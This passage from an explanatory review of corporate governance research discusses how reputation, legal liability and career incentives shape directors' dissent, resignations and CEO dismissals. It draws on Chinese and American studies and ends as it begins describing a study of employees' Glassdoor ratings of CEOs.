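- A director in the first of the two terms that Chinese rules allow was about five points less likely to dissent than one in the second.
- Directors with more press coverage or more board seats were more likely to dissent. A rise of one standard deviation in press coverage added about four points.
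- Directors with a social tie to the chairman, the CEO or the ultimate owner were less likely to dissent.

The results for age and press coverage support Fama and Jensen. Younger directors have more of their careers ahead of them, and well-known directors have more to lose if they approve something that turns out badly. Age made a difference only among directors who already had a reputation. Among those with press coverage, being ten years older lowered the chance of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of 45.6%.

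The result for first terms supports Levit and Malenko. First-term directors need the company to reappoint them, so they have a reason to please the people in charge. Longer experience in the industry did not explain the difference.

A director's main job also mattered. Lawyers had nearly twice the odds of dissenting as directors from miscellaneous other professions, while people who ran other companies were the least likely to dissent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that lawyers are more aware of the legal risks and that CEOs sympathise with management. The finding about lawyers is less certain than the others because Ma and Khanna found no significant difference for them in their Chinese data.

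### Whether dissent paid off

Independent directors who dissented lost their seats on that board more often than those who did not. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 10.7% of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other independent directors. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of the others. But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues from the same board who had not dissented.

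Jiang and colleagues conclude that the market rewards dissent, but the reward looks small once the losses are included. A first-term director who dissents is 11 percentage points less likely to be reappointed, an average loss of 0.11 seats, which cancels most of the gain.

Well-known directors dissented more often, but only the less well-known dissenters gained a significant number of new seats. Well-known dissenters faced no significantly higher risk of losing the seat they had. They may have dissented to protect their reputations, or because dissenting was unlikely to hurt them.

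Dissent also gave some protection against punishment. When regulators sanctioned a company, they penalised 44% of its independent directors on average, but a director who had dissented had an estimated 31% chance of being penalised. But regulators tended to treat all the independent directors on a board alike if any of them had objected, so a cautious director could stay silent and hope that a colleague would speak up.

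Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from the opinions that Chinese independent directors must publish on important decisions. Between 2005 and 2010, 138 of 10,142 opinions were critical or withheld approval. Investors seemed to value the directors who issued them. Share prices rose slightly at the other companies where these directors served on the board, mainly where controlling shareholders had less power. But the directors' average number of board seats fell from 1.59 to 1.02 within two years.

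That fall overstates how much objecting harms a director's career. Many of the directors would have lost seats anyway under the six-year limit. Directors who had objected lost about 0.25 seats a year, compared with 0.14 for directors who had not. The companies that received critical opinions were also losing money on average, and their directors might have struggled to find new seats whatever they had said. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing directors from the same board, so their estimate probably better reflects how dissent itself affects a career.

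Du and colleagues attribute the lack of reward to the power of controlling shareholders, who often decide who joins a Chinese board and may not want a vigilant director. Consistent with this, they found that a director who had objected at one company was more likely than others to keep a seat at a second company if that company's controlling shareholders were weak. The advantage shrank as those shareholders' power grew, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Levit and Malenko's model predicts a similar pattern.

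Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, found that directors who were more central in the network of shared board seats were more likely to dissent. They suggest this may be because central directors hear more from other companies, which helps them check what management tells them, and because news of their conduct travels further. The effect was weaker for independent directors. If reputation were the main reason, one might expect the effect to be stronger for them, since the market for board seats matters more to them than to executives. Better information may therefore explain much of the effect, as it may for the well-connected American directors who dismissed CEOs more readily in Petrou and colleagues' study.

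Most of the Chinese votes had little to do with dismissing a CEO. Only about 14% of the disputed proposals concerned the selection, appointment or departure of directors and executives, and 92% of all disputed proposals still passed. Some evidence from South Korea does link board dissent to CEO dismissal. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2022 study by Kang, Kim and Oh found that boards that had rejected a proposal were more likely to replace poorly performing CEOs in the following years.

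### What happens to directors who remove a chief executive

Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, asked whether directors gain or lose standing when their board fires a CEO. Most finance research treats a dismissal as a sign of good monitoring, but shareholders may wonder why it was necessary. An earlier draft gives the example of J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, which fired its CEO, Ron Johnson, in April 2013. Within hours, an analyst said the directors should resign too.

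The effect is hard to measure at the company itself, because its shareholders may simply be angry about poor results. The number of board seats a director holds is also an imperfect measure, because directors give up some seats by choice. Von Meyerinck and colleagues therefore looked at how shareholders voted on the same directors at other companies.

Suppose a director sits on the boards of a retailer and a chipmaker, and the retailer fires its CEO. At the chipmaker's last election before the firing, 6% of votes were against the director or withheld, and at the next one, 7.5% were. If opposition to other directors in the chip industry rose by 0.3 percentage points over the same period, the estimated effect of the dismissal is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 points. The chipmaker had nothing to do with the retailer's troubles, so its shareholders are presumably reacting to what they have learned about the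 director.

The study covered 206 forced departures at S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2017. It compared 607 re-elections of directors who had been on those boards with almost 88,000 other re-elections. Its definition of a forced departure was stricter than Parrino's because it also required the CEO to leave the company altogether within a month.

Votes withheld from or cast against the directors involved rose by 1.20 percentage points more than for other directors in the same industry and year, a 19.6% increase on the average of 6.1%. Compared with other directors of the same company, the increase was 0.88 points. The increase did not reverse at later elections.

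An increase of that size will almost never make a director lose an election. But it was larger than the effect of sitting on the board of a company that had to correct its accounts (0.5 points) or faced a shareholder lawsuit (about 0.9), and half the effect of a bankruptcy (2.4). The chance of an unusually large protest vote (at least 15%) also rose by almost half.

Von Meyerinck and colleagues tested whether shareholders were instead punishing the directors for the poor results that led to the dismissal. They matched each company that fired its CEO with one that had not but seemed equally likely to, based on its performance and other characteristics. Directors of the companies that fired their CEO still received about one percentage point more opposition at other companies. The result changed little when the researchers also matched companies on the tone of their news coverage.

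The other possibility is that finding a new CEO takes so much time that directors neglect their other boards. If so, a CEO's sudden death should have a similar effect, because it also forces the board into an urgent search, even though the directors are not at fault. Sudden deaths had no significant effect on votes at the directors' other companies. Such deaths are rare, so this test alone could miss a moderate effect, but directors also attended meetings at their other companies as regularly as before.

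### Which dismissals shareholders punish

The penalty depended on the circumstances of the dismissal and on the director's position.

| | Significant penalty | No significant penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissal | Poor company performance | Other reasons |
| CEO's time in office | 3 to 13 years | Under 3 years, or over 13 |
| When the director joined | Under the dismissed CEO | Before the CEO took office |
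| Director's committees | Nominating or pay committee | Neither |

The penalty was also about twice as large if the board had no permanent successor ready. The researchers' 2025 summary of the published version applies this finding to Intel, whose board gave Pat Gelsinger the choice of retiring or being removed and then appointed two interim co-CEOs.

Von Meyerinck and colleagues conclude that shareholders punish directors for acting late or being unprepared. That is plausible, but the right-hand column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of its groups are so small that a penalty would be hard to detect. Only about 12% of the dismissals had reasons other than poor performance, and only 2% came after 13 years. The researchers found no group of directors who gained support after a dismissal, which is hard to reconcile with Fama and Jensen's argument.

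Directors who had helped to choose the CEO but left the board before the dismissal were not penalised. Shareholders therefore seem to blame directors for being on the board when the CEO is dismissed, not for choosing badly. This gives a director who expects a dismissal a reason to resign first.

Directors can oppose the CEO more safely if they wait until the damage is public, as in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, but shareholders punish directors for dismissals that come this late. Acting early protects a director's reputation with shareholders but increases the risk of being the only board member to oppose the CEO.

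### Later careers

The February 2021 draft of the paper reported no lasting loss of board seats for the directors. Later versions add, without reversing this finding, that directors were more likely to leave the market for board seats altogether.

In the 2023 version, directors involved in a dismissal were 7.6 percentage points more likely than other directors to lose at least one seat within a year, mainly at the company that had fired its CEO. Within five years they were 8.7 points more likely to have gained a new seat, so they had no net loss of seats relative to other directors. The new seats tended to be at smaller companies, which usually pay less and carry less prestige.

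These directors were also 12.1 percentage points more likely to hold no board seats a year later. This estimate is surprisingly large, since only 13.1% of directors in the sample lost even one seat within a year, and its direction is more believable than its size. Some of these directors may also have chosen to retire after an exhausting year.

Von Meyerinck and colleagues report that Farrell and Whidbee (2000) found outside directors more likely to leave the company after a CEO was dismissed, but that those who stayed were more likely to gain board seats at other companies. The directors who stayed may have been the ones who handled the dismissal well, so their success does not mean that firing a CEO helps the average director.

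Ellis, Guo and Mobbs (2020) found in *How Does Forced-CEO-Turnover Experience Affect Directors?* that directors who had been through a CEO's dismissal gained slightly fewer additional board seats. But directors who kept the CEO of a poorly performing company did worse still. A director already on the board of a failing company may therefore lose less by firing the CEO than by keeping them.

This conflicts with the matched comparison by von Meyerinck and colleagues, in which directors who kept their CEO lost less support. That comparison measures shareholders' votes soon after the event, whereas the other study measures board seats, which depend on what other boards think over several years. By then, a company that kept a bad CEO may be in deeper trouble.

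Ellis and colleagues also found that directors with experience of a dismissal were more willing to fire the CEO of another underperforming company. Shareholders of poorly performing companies reacted well when such a director joined the board. One experienced director might therefore make it easier to assemble a majority for dismissal. But companies in trouble may recruit these directors because they already expect to replace the CEO, in which case the director's experience would explain less of the result.

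### Who knows which side a director took

None of the American studies observed how individual directors voted. In the data of von Meyerinck and colleagues, a director who defended the CEO to the end counts the same as one who led the removal. Shareholders usually cannot tell them apart either. Losing votes after a dismissal gives a director a reason to hope that none happens, but not to oppose one that already has a majority. Once four of seven directors have agreed, a fifth can join them without changing what shareholders see.

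Other directors and executives are more likely than outsiders to hear who started a move against a chief executive. In 2003, James Westphal and Poonam Khanna used surveys of directors at large American companies to study how they treat a director who has helped a board gain control over management. They asked about what they called social distancing, such as whether fellow directors had stopped inviting a director to informal meetings, asking for their advice or taking up their comments in discussion. Directors who had taken part in changes that gave one board more control over management reported more social distancing on their other boards. Those who had experienced it were less likely to take part in such changes again.

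Zhang and colleagues cite this research as evidence that the corporate elite punishes directors who introduce conflict. However, the research relies on directors' own reports, and those who expect hostility may be quicker to notice it. The deterrent effect also seems to contradict Ellis and colleagues' finding that experienced directors became more willing to fire a CEO. Perhaps removing a CEO teaches directors how to do it but also makes it less pleasant to do again. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much a director needs the goodwill of other executives.

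In the United States, the people who can best identify which directors rebelled are often those most likely to sympathise with the CEO. Directors who care about their reputation therefore have reason to be cautious early on, when two or three of them would have to oppose the CEO openly. Reputation matters less once a majority supports removal, because many directors then share the blame. It gives directors the strongest reason to side with the CEO when they hope for reappointment or for seats at companies that other CEOs dominate.

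Reputation is more likely to push a director away from the CEO when outsiders can see who objected and also influence the director's next appointment. In the United States, large institutional investors come closest to meeting both conditions. The vote penalty was at least 60% larger where the same institutions held above-average stakes in both of a director's companies. Legal liability has a similar effect where an objection on the record offers some protection, as in China. Directors with secure reputations, or in their last permitted term, can also oppose management at less risk.

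These pressures are weaker on a nonprofit board, whose members do not face shareholder elections and may not want seats at listed companies. A professor or a doctor on such a board presumably cares more about what colleagues in the same field think. Those colleagues could favour either side, depending on whether they see the CEO's removal as principled or reckless.

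## Directors who resign instead of voting against the chief executive

A director who has lost confidence in the chief executive can also leave the board. Delaware law lets directors resign at any time by notifying the company. Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, note that a resignation does not require the board's acceptance and that directors can generally leave for any reason.

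Resigning is often the least costly choice for a director. Suppose a director expects another $100,000 in fees from the seat and thinks the CEO will stay unless someone acts. A scandal would cost the director $300,000 in lost seats on other boards, and the chance of one is 50% under this CEO and 10% under a new one. A director who opposes the CEO and loses forfeits the seat and $100,000 in offers from other boards.

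- Staying silent is worth $100,000 − 50% × $300,000, or −$50,000.
- Opposing the CEO is worth $70,000 if it succeeds and −$100,000 if it fails. With a 40% chance of success, that averages −$32,000.
- Leaving quietly is worth $0.

This director resigns. Opposing the CEO would be better only if the chance of success were above 59%, and staying silent would be better only if the chance of a scandal were below a third. So the directors who are most worried about the CEO, and whom a coalition most needs, can have the strongest reason to resign. Each resignation also lowers the remaining directors' chance of success, which may prompt some of them to resign too.

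Resigning carries risks for a director. Bates, Becher and Wilson (2016), in *Performance-Based Turnover on Corporate Boards*, found that directors who left after poor performance were less likely to obtain new board seats. Eckstein and Granov add that two Delaware decisions in 2013, *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi*, made directors fear personal liability if they resign in protest. A director who resigns is therefore better off leaving early and saying little about the reasons.

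### Who leaves large companies

In *Time for Me to Fly*, Boivie, Graffin and Pollock (2012) followed 2,266 outside directors of large American companies from 1996 to 2003, on every board where they served. Earlier researchers had mostly studied departures after bankruptcies or accounting scandals and assumed that companies had pushed the directors out. Boivie and colleagues argue that most directors leave by choice or mutual consent, and they treat a departure as evidence of what the director values.

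Directors were less likely to leave if the company was prestigious or if they had influence on the board, for example as chair of the board or a main committee. They were more likely to leave if they sat on other boards or ran another company. Lawsuits and corrections to the accounts reduced the appeal of a prestigious board. At companies with little prestige, the same events made directors less likely to leave, perhaps because those directors had fewer other offers.

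These results suggest that the directors best placed to lead a move against the CEO tend to stay. A coalition may also lose little when a director who is a busy CEO elsewhere resigns, since directors who ran other companies were the least likely to dissent in Jiang and colleagues' Chinese data.

The finding about busy directors is uncertain, however. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) found that directors who were executives of other companies or held more board seats were slightly less likely to leave in a given year. Directors who had just joined another board were about 21% more likely to leave, so a new commitment may matter more than the number of existing ones. Members of the audit, pay and nominating committees left less often, which is consistent with the other study's finding about influence.

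### Leaving before bad news

Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied whether independent directors leave because they expect trouble, using 7,154 departures at 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. Most of the departures were predictable from factors such as age, with being 70 or older roughly tripling a director's chance of leaving in a given year.

The researchers estimated each director's chance of staying another year from the director's age, other commitments, attendance and committee seats, and from the company's size and performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the estimated chance of staying was above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises by this measure.

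In the year after a surprise departure, companies were more likely to suffer several kinds of bad event.

| Event | Average chance in a year | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

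Investors also reacted worse to acquisitions that these companies announced, by 1.7 percentage points. Expected departures did not predict trouble.

The increases are large relative to the averages, but one surprise departure is still a weak warning. Among 1,000 companies that lost a director this way, about 31 more than usual would have a bad event, and most would have none. Share prices fell by 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcements, and these companies' shares trailed others over the following year, so investors had apparently noticed only part of the problem at first.

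Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that directors mostly leave because they anticipate trouble and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. To test whether losing a good director could itself cause the trouble, they studied 124 directors who died, since a death creates a vacancy but is not a response to coming trouble. The deaths did not significantly lower profitability or raise the chance of a bad event overall.

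That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the pattern itself, because the number of deaths is small and the estimates are imprecise. For extreme falls in the share price, the test gave weak evidence that losing a director does some harm.

None of the events in the study is a dispute over the CEO. But if directors leave when they expect false accounts or a lawsuit to become public, some of those who leave will have the best grounds for replacing the CEO.

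### Why the stated reasons are incomplete

American listed companies report directors' departures on Form 8-K, a filing for major events between regular reports, so the form's rules determine which disputes researchers can see. According to Gerdes's *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article, from 1979 a company had to disclose a disagreement only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked for publication. Since August 2004, a company has had to disclose a disagreement whenever one of its officers knows it is why the director left, even without a letter.

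Agrawal and Chen (2017) used such letters in *Boardroom brawls* to study disputes that ended in a resignation. According to Gerdes's description of a draft, they found about 1,100 letters from 1994 to 2006 and traced 181 resignations to a dispute. The disputes concerned how the board worked, managers who put their own interests first, strategy and finance. Directors who had joined recently were more likely to be involved, as were entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers.

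Share prices fell significantly when the disputes became public, and fell more when the departing director was an insider. The stock exchange was also more likely to delist the companies' shares in the following year. The companies had already been performing poorly, so the resignations were probably more a symptom of their problems than the cause.

These disputes are unlikely to be typical. Until 2004 they became public only when a director wanted them to, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues describe the sample as 80 small companies. The sample has more than two resignations per company, which suggests that unhappy directors often leave together or in quick succession.

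Large companies hardly ever report such disputes. Eckstein and Granov collected 3,825 filings on the departure of directors and senior executives from S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. Only four filings, covering twelve directors, attributed a departure to a disagreement. The public usually knew about the dispute before the company filed.

Some unexplained departures are routine, but others follow an undisclosed disagreement. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company reported only that he would not stand for re-election. Later press reports described his objections to its spending on the metaverse, a planned virtual world. In 2006, Thomas Perkins left Hewlett-Packard's board over its decision to ask another director to resign. The company did not disclose the disagreement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, brought proceedings against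 it.

The main limit on research into resignations is that a director's stated reason may not be the real one. A director who tried to remove the CEO and failed may cite "too many commitments", just like a director who really has too many. Researchers can count unexpected departures, but they cannot tell how many began with doubts about the CEO.

### Opposing first and leaving afterwards

Evidence from China suggests that some directors try opposition before they resign. A revised Securities Law took effect there on March 1, 2020 and increased the penalties for directors of companies that publish false accounts. In *Exodus*, Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022) put the increase at 17-fold and used the law as a natural experiment, comparing behaviour before and after the change.

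A director who cares only about money will stay while

annual fee ≥ chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

With a fee of $10,000 and a penalty of $40,000, the job is worth keeping as long as the chance of a penalty is below 25%. If the penalty rises 17-fold, to $680,000, the limit drops to about 1.5%, so a director may have to leave even if their opinion of the company has not changed.

Resignations became more frequent after the law took effect, particularly at companies that were more likely to misreport and at those that paid directors less. The COVID-19 pandemic was spreading at the time and might have led directors to resign for other reasons, but it does not explain as easily why they left the riskier companies in particular.

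Directors' dissent often preceded their resignations. Beneish and colleagues found that directors dissented mainly when they could not establish whether the company's financial reports were reliable. A later version of the study, summarised in Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, treats dissent and resignation as complementary signals of the risk of false accounts. A director who asks for evidence, fails to get it, objects and then resigns is taking successive steps in the same dispute.

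Some directors who objected to the accounts and then resigned may have hoped to change them and left when they could not. Others may have already decided to leave and objected to protect themselves. Ma and Khanna's finding that Chinese directors dissent far more often in their last 60 days on the board fits either explanation. In both cases, dissent can warn colleagues that they may soon lose an ally.

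The new directors at these companies had characteristics that suggested weaker monitoring. The harsher penalties seem to have driven out some of the more careful directors. Three times as many companies bought liability insurance for their directors, and two years after the law passed, regulators exempted independent directors from penalties in some circumstances.

### Leaving when a new chief executive arrives

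Directors may also leave before they have any record by which to judge a CEO. *Director departure following political ideology (in)congruence with an incoming CEO* (Busenbark, Bundy and Chin, 2023) examined 203 listed American companies that changed their CEO between 2008 and 2012. It used political donations to place each director and CEO on a scale from liberal to conservative.

Directors whose politics differed from the new CEO's were more likely to leave, and those who shared the CEO's politics were more likely to stay (Roddel, 2023, *Directors who disagree politically with an incoming CEO are more likely to leave*). Disagreement seemed to have a stronger effect than agreement, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary. The effect was weaker when the director and the CEO already had experience with each other.

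Donations are a rough guide to people's politics, and some executives give for business reasons. MacLellan (2023), in *Board members who don't share a CEO's political views are likely to leave*, also points out that the data come from before CEOs commonly took public positions on political issues. The effect of political differences on directors' departures could be stronger now, or weaker if boards have started to check candidates' politics before they hire.

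These departures can shape a board long before anyone proposes dismissing the CEO. A new CEO may gain a more sympathetic board without removing anyone, because the directors who feel least comfortable leave and their successors join under the new CEO. Co-option would then rise even if the CEO did not help choose the successors.

### What a vacancy does to a coalition

Suppose three directors on a board of seven want to remove the CEO. The CEO sits on the board and has three supporters, so the CEO's side has four votes. If everyone attends, the opponents need to win over one more director. Now suppose one of the three opponents resigns.

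| Situation | For the CEO | Against | Further votes the opponents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resignation | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One opponent resigns | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The CEO's side fills the seat | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| The opponent changes sides instead of resigning | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A supporter of the CEO changes sides instead | 3 | 4 | 0 |

With six directors left, winning over one of the CEO's supporters produces only a 3–3 tie, which is not enough to remove the CEO. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the remaining directors can fill the vacancy, so the CEO's four votes are enough to choose the replacement. The charter, the bylaws or an investor agreement may give that choice to someone else. If they don't, the resignation leaves the opponents with as few votes as if their colleague had sided with the CEO.

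A change of vote is easier to reverse than a resignation. A director who switches to the CEO's side still sees the company's figures, hears the arguments of the CEO's opponents and can rejoin them after another bad quarter. A director who resigns can do none of this, and the successor may serve for years.

An opponent's resignation does most damage to the effort to remove a chief executive when the opponents have a majority of one. If one of four opponents on a seven-member board leaves before the vote, the board splits 3–3 and the CEO survives. That director would help the others far more by voting first and resigning afterwards. Delaware law also lets a director give notice of a resignation that takes effect later and, by default, vote on the replacement in the meantime, so the four could choose another opponent of the CEO. The opponents gain if a supporter of the CEO leaves, which is one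 reason to look closely at the departures from OpenAI's board before November 2023.

A resignation can reveal a director's doubt about the CEO, but the director's vote is worth more to the coalition. In the earlier example of five directors who all doubt the CEO, an honest conversation between two of them made each 92% sure of a majority, when they needed to be 70% sure. Suppose instead that one of the two resigns, the others correctly guess why, and a firm supporter of the CEO takes the seat. Each remaining doubter has learned as much about the CEO as in the conversation, but is 69.6% sure of a majority and needs to be 69.9% sure, so they all stay silent.

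Directors who resign together and publicly may still influence the company. At the Williams Companies, an American pipeline operator, six directors including the chairman resigned in 2016 after they failed to oust the chief executive, Alan Armstrong. According to Eckstein and Granov, the share price fell by almost 6% within a week, and the company then brought in more independent directors. Over the following months the shares rose by nearly half, though other events may explain much of the rise.

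Armstrong kept his job, so the six directors did not get what they wanted, but their resignations did put pressure on the company, largely from investors and the press. A nonprofit has no share price to fall, and often nobody outside the board can elect new directors, so a protest resignation there may simply leave the CEO's supporters in control.

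## Executives and employees as allies or opponents of the chief executive

Directors who stay on the board and try to remove a chief executive need someone to run the company afterwards and facts that the CEO may withhold, as happened at one of the Israeli companies. A finance chief or division head already has the operating figures and may be able to take over. Opposition therefore often starts among the executives, before any director has raised the idea with a colleague.

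Ties between directors and these executives may help a board supervise the CEO. *Protecting Your Friends* cites evidence for this from Hoitash and Mkrtchyan (2022) and contrasts it with studies in which directors' ties to the CEO weaken supervision.

An executive who hopes to become CEO has a reason to make the current one look bad. Suppose a director thinks there is a 50% chance that the CEO is bad. If a disinterested executive would complain about 60% of bad CEOs and 20% of good ones, a complaint raises the director's estimate to 75%. If an ambitious executive would complain about 80% of bad CEOs and 60% of good ones, a complaint raises the estimate to only 57%. The complaints of executives with the strongest motive to approach the board may therefore be the least informative, unless they bring documents.

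### A chief executive's power over time

Ocasio (1994), in *Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power*, tested two rival accounts of how executives and directors come to oppose a CEO, using American industrial corporations from 1960 to 1990. In the first, the institutionalization of power, people come to take the CEO's authority for granted, so the CEO becomes harder to remove each year. In the second, the circulation of power, rivals inside the company grow stronger the longer the CEO serves, and bad times give them a chance to challenge the CEO. Ocasio used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a CEO who has served a given length of time will leave at that point.

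The rate of succession rose during a CEO's first decade, as the circulation account predicts, and then declined slowly, as the other account predicts.

The decline is weaker evidence of hardening power than it looks, because the CEOs most likely to lose the job tend to leave first. If half of all new CEOs have a 15% chance of losing the job each year, and the other half, who are abler or own more shares, have a 3% chance, the average is 9% in the first year. After ten years most of the first group have gone and the average among the survivors is 5.5%, although no individual CEO has become safer. This sorting can only lower the rate, so it cannot explain the rise in the first decade. Retirement might explain part of the rise, because Ocasio measured succession, not dismissal.

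Economic adversity led to the circulation of power when combined with long prior board tenure and a large board. In bad times, CEOs also left more often when more executives sat on the board, which contradicts the usual view that executives protect their boss. These executives may have known earlier than outsiders that the CEO was failing, as Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu assume in their model, or they may have wanted the CEO's job.

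Rivals can also disagree with the CEO about what the company should do. In *The circulation of corporate control*, Ocasio and Kim (1999) studied whether new CEOs of large American manufacturers came from finance, production or another function. They describe the choice of a CEO as an ideological struggle as well as a contest for the top position. An executive may therefore oppose a competent CEO because they disagree about the company's direction.

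### Executives who want the job

Shen and Cannella (2002), in *Power dynamics within top management and their impacts on CEO dismissal*, studied dismissals in which an insider replaced the CEO, because senior executives gain most from these. They followed 387 large American corporations and proposed that four factors matter: whether the CEO came from outside the company, how long the CEO had served, how many other executives sat on the board, and how many shares senior executives owned.

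CEOs hired from outside might be more vulnerable to dismissal because they start with few allies, and new CEOs because they have had little time to replace rivals. An executive with a board seat meets the outside directors regularly and can show them, without saying anything disloyal, that someone else could run the company. If the directors then turn against the CEO, that executive is the obvious successor. Shen and Cannella conclude that senior executives often play an important part in dismissals.

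An insider's promotion is poor evidence of a plot, because most new CEOs are insiders. Insiders made up 73% of new S&P 500 chief executives in 2025, according to the newsletter CEO in the News, which cites Spencer Stuart.

In a doctoral thesis covering 3,648 company-years, Schepker found, as earlier work had, that boards with fewer executives were less likely to dismiss the CEO. Boards were also less likely to dismiss CEOs who had served longer, which appears to conflict with Ocasio's finding that the risk rose over the first ten years. The two results may be compatible if ordinary retirements produced much of the rise Ocasio found.

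Rivals may need poor results to point to before they can oust a CEO. In *Three Essays on Structural Power in Corporate Governance*, another doctoral thesis, Del Sordo (2025) examined whether poor performance is a necessary condition for dismissal. Del Sordo looked for a level of performance above which dismissals hardly ever happen, rather than estimating turnover-performance sensitivity. At S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2021, boards typically dismissed a CEO only if total shareholder return was in the bottom half of its range. There was almost no such limit for return on assets.

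The bottom half of a range of returns can contain most companies. If returns ran from −80% to 200%, the bottom half would include returns of up to 60%, which would please most shareholders. On that reading, a CEO with good returns may lack the protection that spectacular returns provide, which leaves executives plenty of room to make a case.

Del Sordo's second essay, on CEOs whom boards dismiss early, finds that the fit between the new CEO and the predecessor is central to these dismissals. A predecessor who keeps control of the succession, or does not fully give up power, can leave the new CEO with less authority than the title suggests. Unhappy executives can then also turn to the former CEO.

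### A successor within reach

A board may react faster to bad results if one of its own members could take over as CEO. *CEOs Under Fire* (Mobbs, 2013) tested this by separating inside directors who also sat on other companies' boards from those who did not. Outside seats suggest that other companies value an executive, and the executives who held them were more likely to become CEO.

When such an executive sat on the board, forced CEO turnover was more sensitive to accounting performance, and CEO pay was more sensitive to the share price. Both results held after Mobbs allowed for the possibility that certain kinds of company attract talented insiders.

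However, a ready successor does not always make a board stricter. Mobbs and Raheja (2008), in *Internal Managerial Promotions*, compared companies that groom one designated successor with those where several executives compete for the job. CEO turnover was less sensitive to performance at companies with a designated successor. These companies tended to need a CEO with specialised knowledge of the business and to have few outside candidates, which may be enough to make a board patient. The successor may also be patient, having been promised the job. But an executive whom other companies want can leave if the board waits too long, which puts some pressure on the directors.

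### Executives who owe the chief executive nothing

Executives can restrain a CEO even when none of them wants the job. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2012), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, call a top executive independent if he or she joined the company before the current CEO was appointed. Coles and colleagues' measure for directors is based on much the same idea.

Companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. Both results held after controlling for board independence. Landier and colleagues suggest that independent-minded executives act as a "counter-power" to the CEO, although they are formally under the CEO's authority. Presumably they can argue, delay or resign, and a CEO who expects resistance has a reason to drop weaker ideas.

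There are other explanations. A company in trouble may hire a new CEO who brings a new team, so poor results could lead to a small share of independent executives. Good executives may also leave a bad CEO. The study measures profits and returns, so it offers only indirect evidence that these executives help a board dismiss a CEO.

A CEO who wants to avoid such resistance can promote friends. *Protecting Your Friends* found that division managers connected to the CEO were better protected from dismissal and about 75% more likely than others to win an internal promotion. The protection also covered connected managers whom the CEO had inherited, so it did not come only from CEOs favouring people they had picked.

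Connected managers who kept their jobs after poor results did not then improve performance, and share prices fell on average when companies announced a connected manager's promotion. Connected managers who lost their jobs were especially unlikely to find another senior executive post, so they have a great deal to lose if the CEO goes. Other executives also have some reason to worry, because Fee and Hadlock (2004), cited in the study, found unusually high turnover among a company's top five managers around a change of CEO.

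Whether executives support the CEO seems to depend a good deal on their outside job prospects. Those who could easily find another job can be frank with the directors, while those with few other options have reason to defend the CEO regardless of the company's results.

### Flattery that turns into resentment

Directors and CEOs may both misjudge which executives are loyal. *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* (Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, 2017) studied what happens to executives who flatter the CEO or pretend to agree with the CEO's opinions. The researchers surveyed CEOs and other top managers at large and mid-sized American public companies, along with journalists. The surveys covered 3,895 relationships between a CEO and a manager over three years, and up to four journalists with whom each executive had spoken (Quartz, *Employees who flatter their bosses are more likely to resent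 them*). Managers reported how often they agreed with or complimented the CEO, and what they had told journalists on or off the record (Hot Air, *Bosses, be warned*, 2017).

Managers who flattered the CEO were likely to become resentful, and resentful managers were more likely to undermine the CEO when they talked to journalists. Flattery was especially likely to lead to resentment if the CEO was a woman or belonged to a racial minority. Chief Executive's *CEOs Beware* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in compliments was associated with a rise of 1.5 to 2 points in resentment, and that a two-point rise doubled the chance of criticism.

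The researchers explain in an article for LSE's business blog that managers find flattering the CEO demeaning because it usually involves some deceit, acknowledges their dependence on the boss, and suggests that they are getting ahead through politics instead of talent. Managers blame the CEO for this. The CEO hears only the compliments and may overestimate the managers' support. The researchers warn that managers who seemed supportive "may suddenly be advocating for the boss's replacement".

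That last step is a prediction, because the surveys measured remarks to journalists and nobody tracked these managers through a CEO's dismissal. The remarks could still influence a board, since Schepker found boards more likely to dismiss CEOs with a more negative reputation in the media. But a director who reads an unnamed insider's criticism in a newspaper may not know whether the insider saw the CEO fail or is just tired of complimenting the CEO.

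*Set up for a Fall* (2018) reviews studies by Westphal and Stern in which managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a CEO were more likely to get the CEO's recommendation for a seat on another board. This complicates Mobbs's finding, because Mobbs treats such seats as a sign of talent and some may reflect the CEO's favour instead. A CEO who recommends managers for these seats may also be helping to create a rival.

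### What employees' approval tells a board

Most employees have no contact with directors and no chance of becoming CEO, but their opinions are now public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Do employees' views matter in corporate governance?*, used approval ratings of CEOs from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously. Their sample covered 1,252 company-years from 338 companies between 2010 and 2018. To keep the ratings representative and current, they used reviews only from current employees, required at least 60 of them, and dropped years in which the CEO changed.

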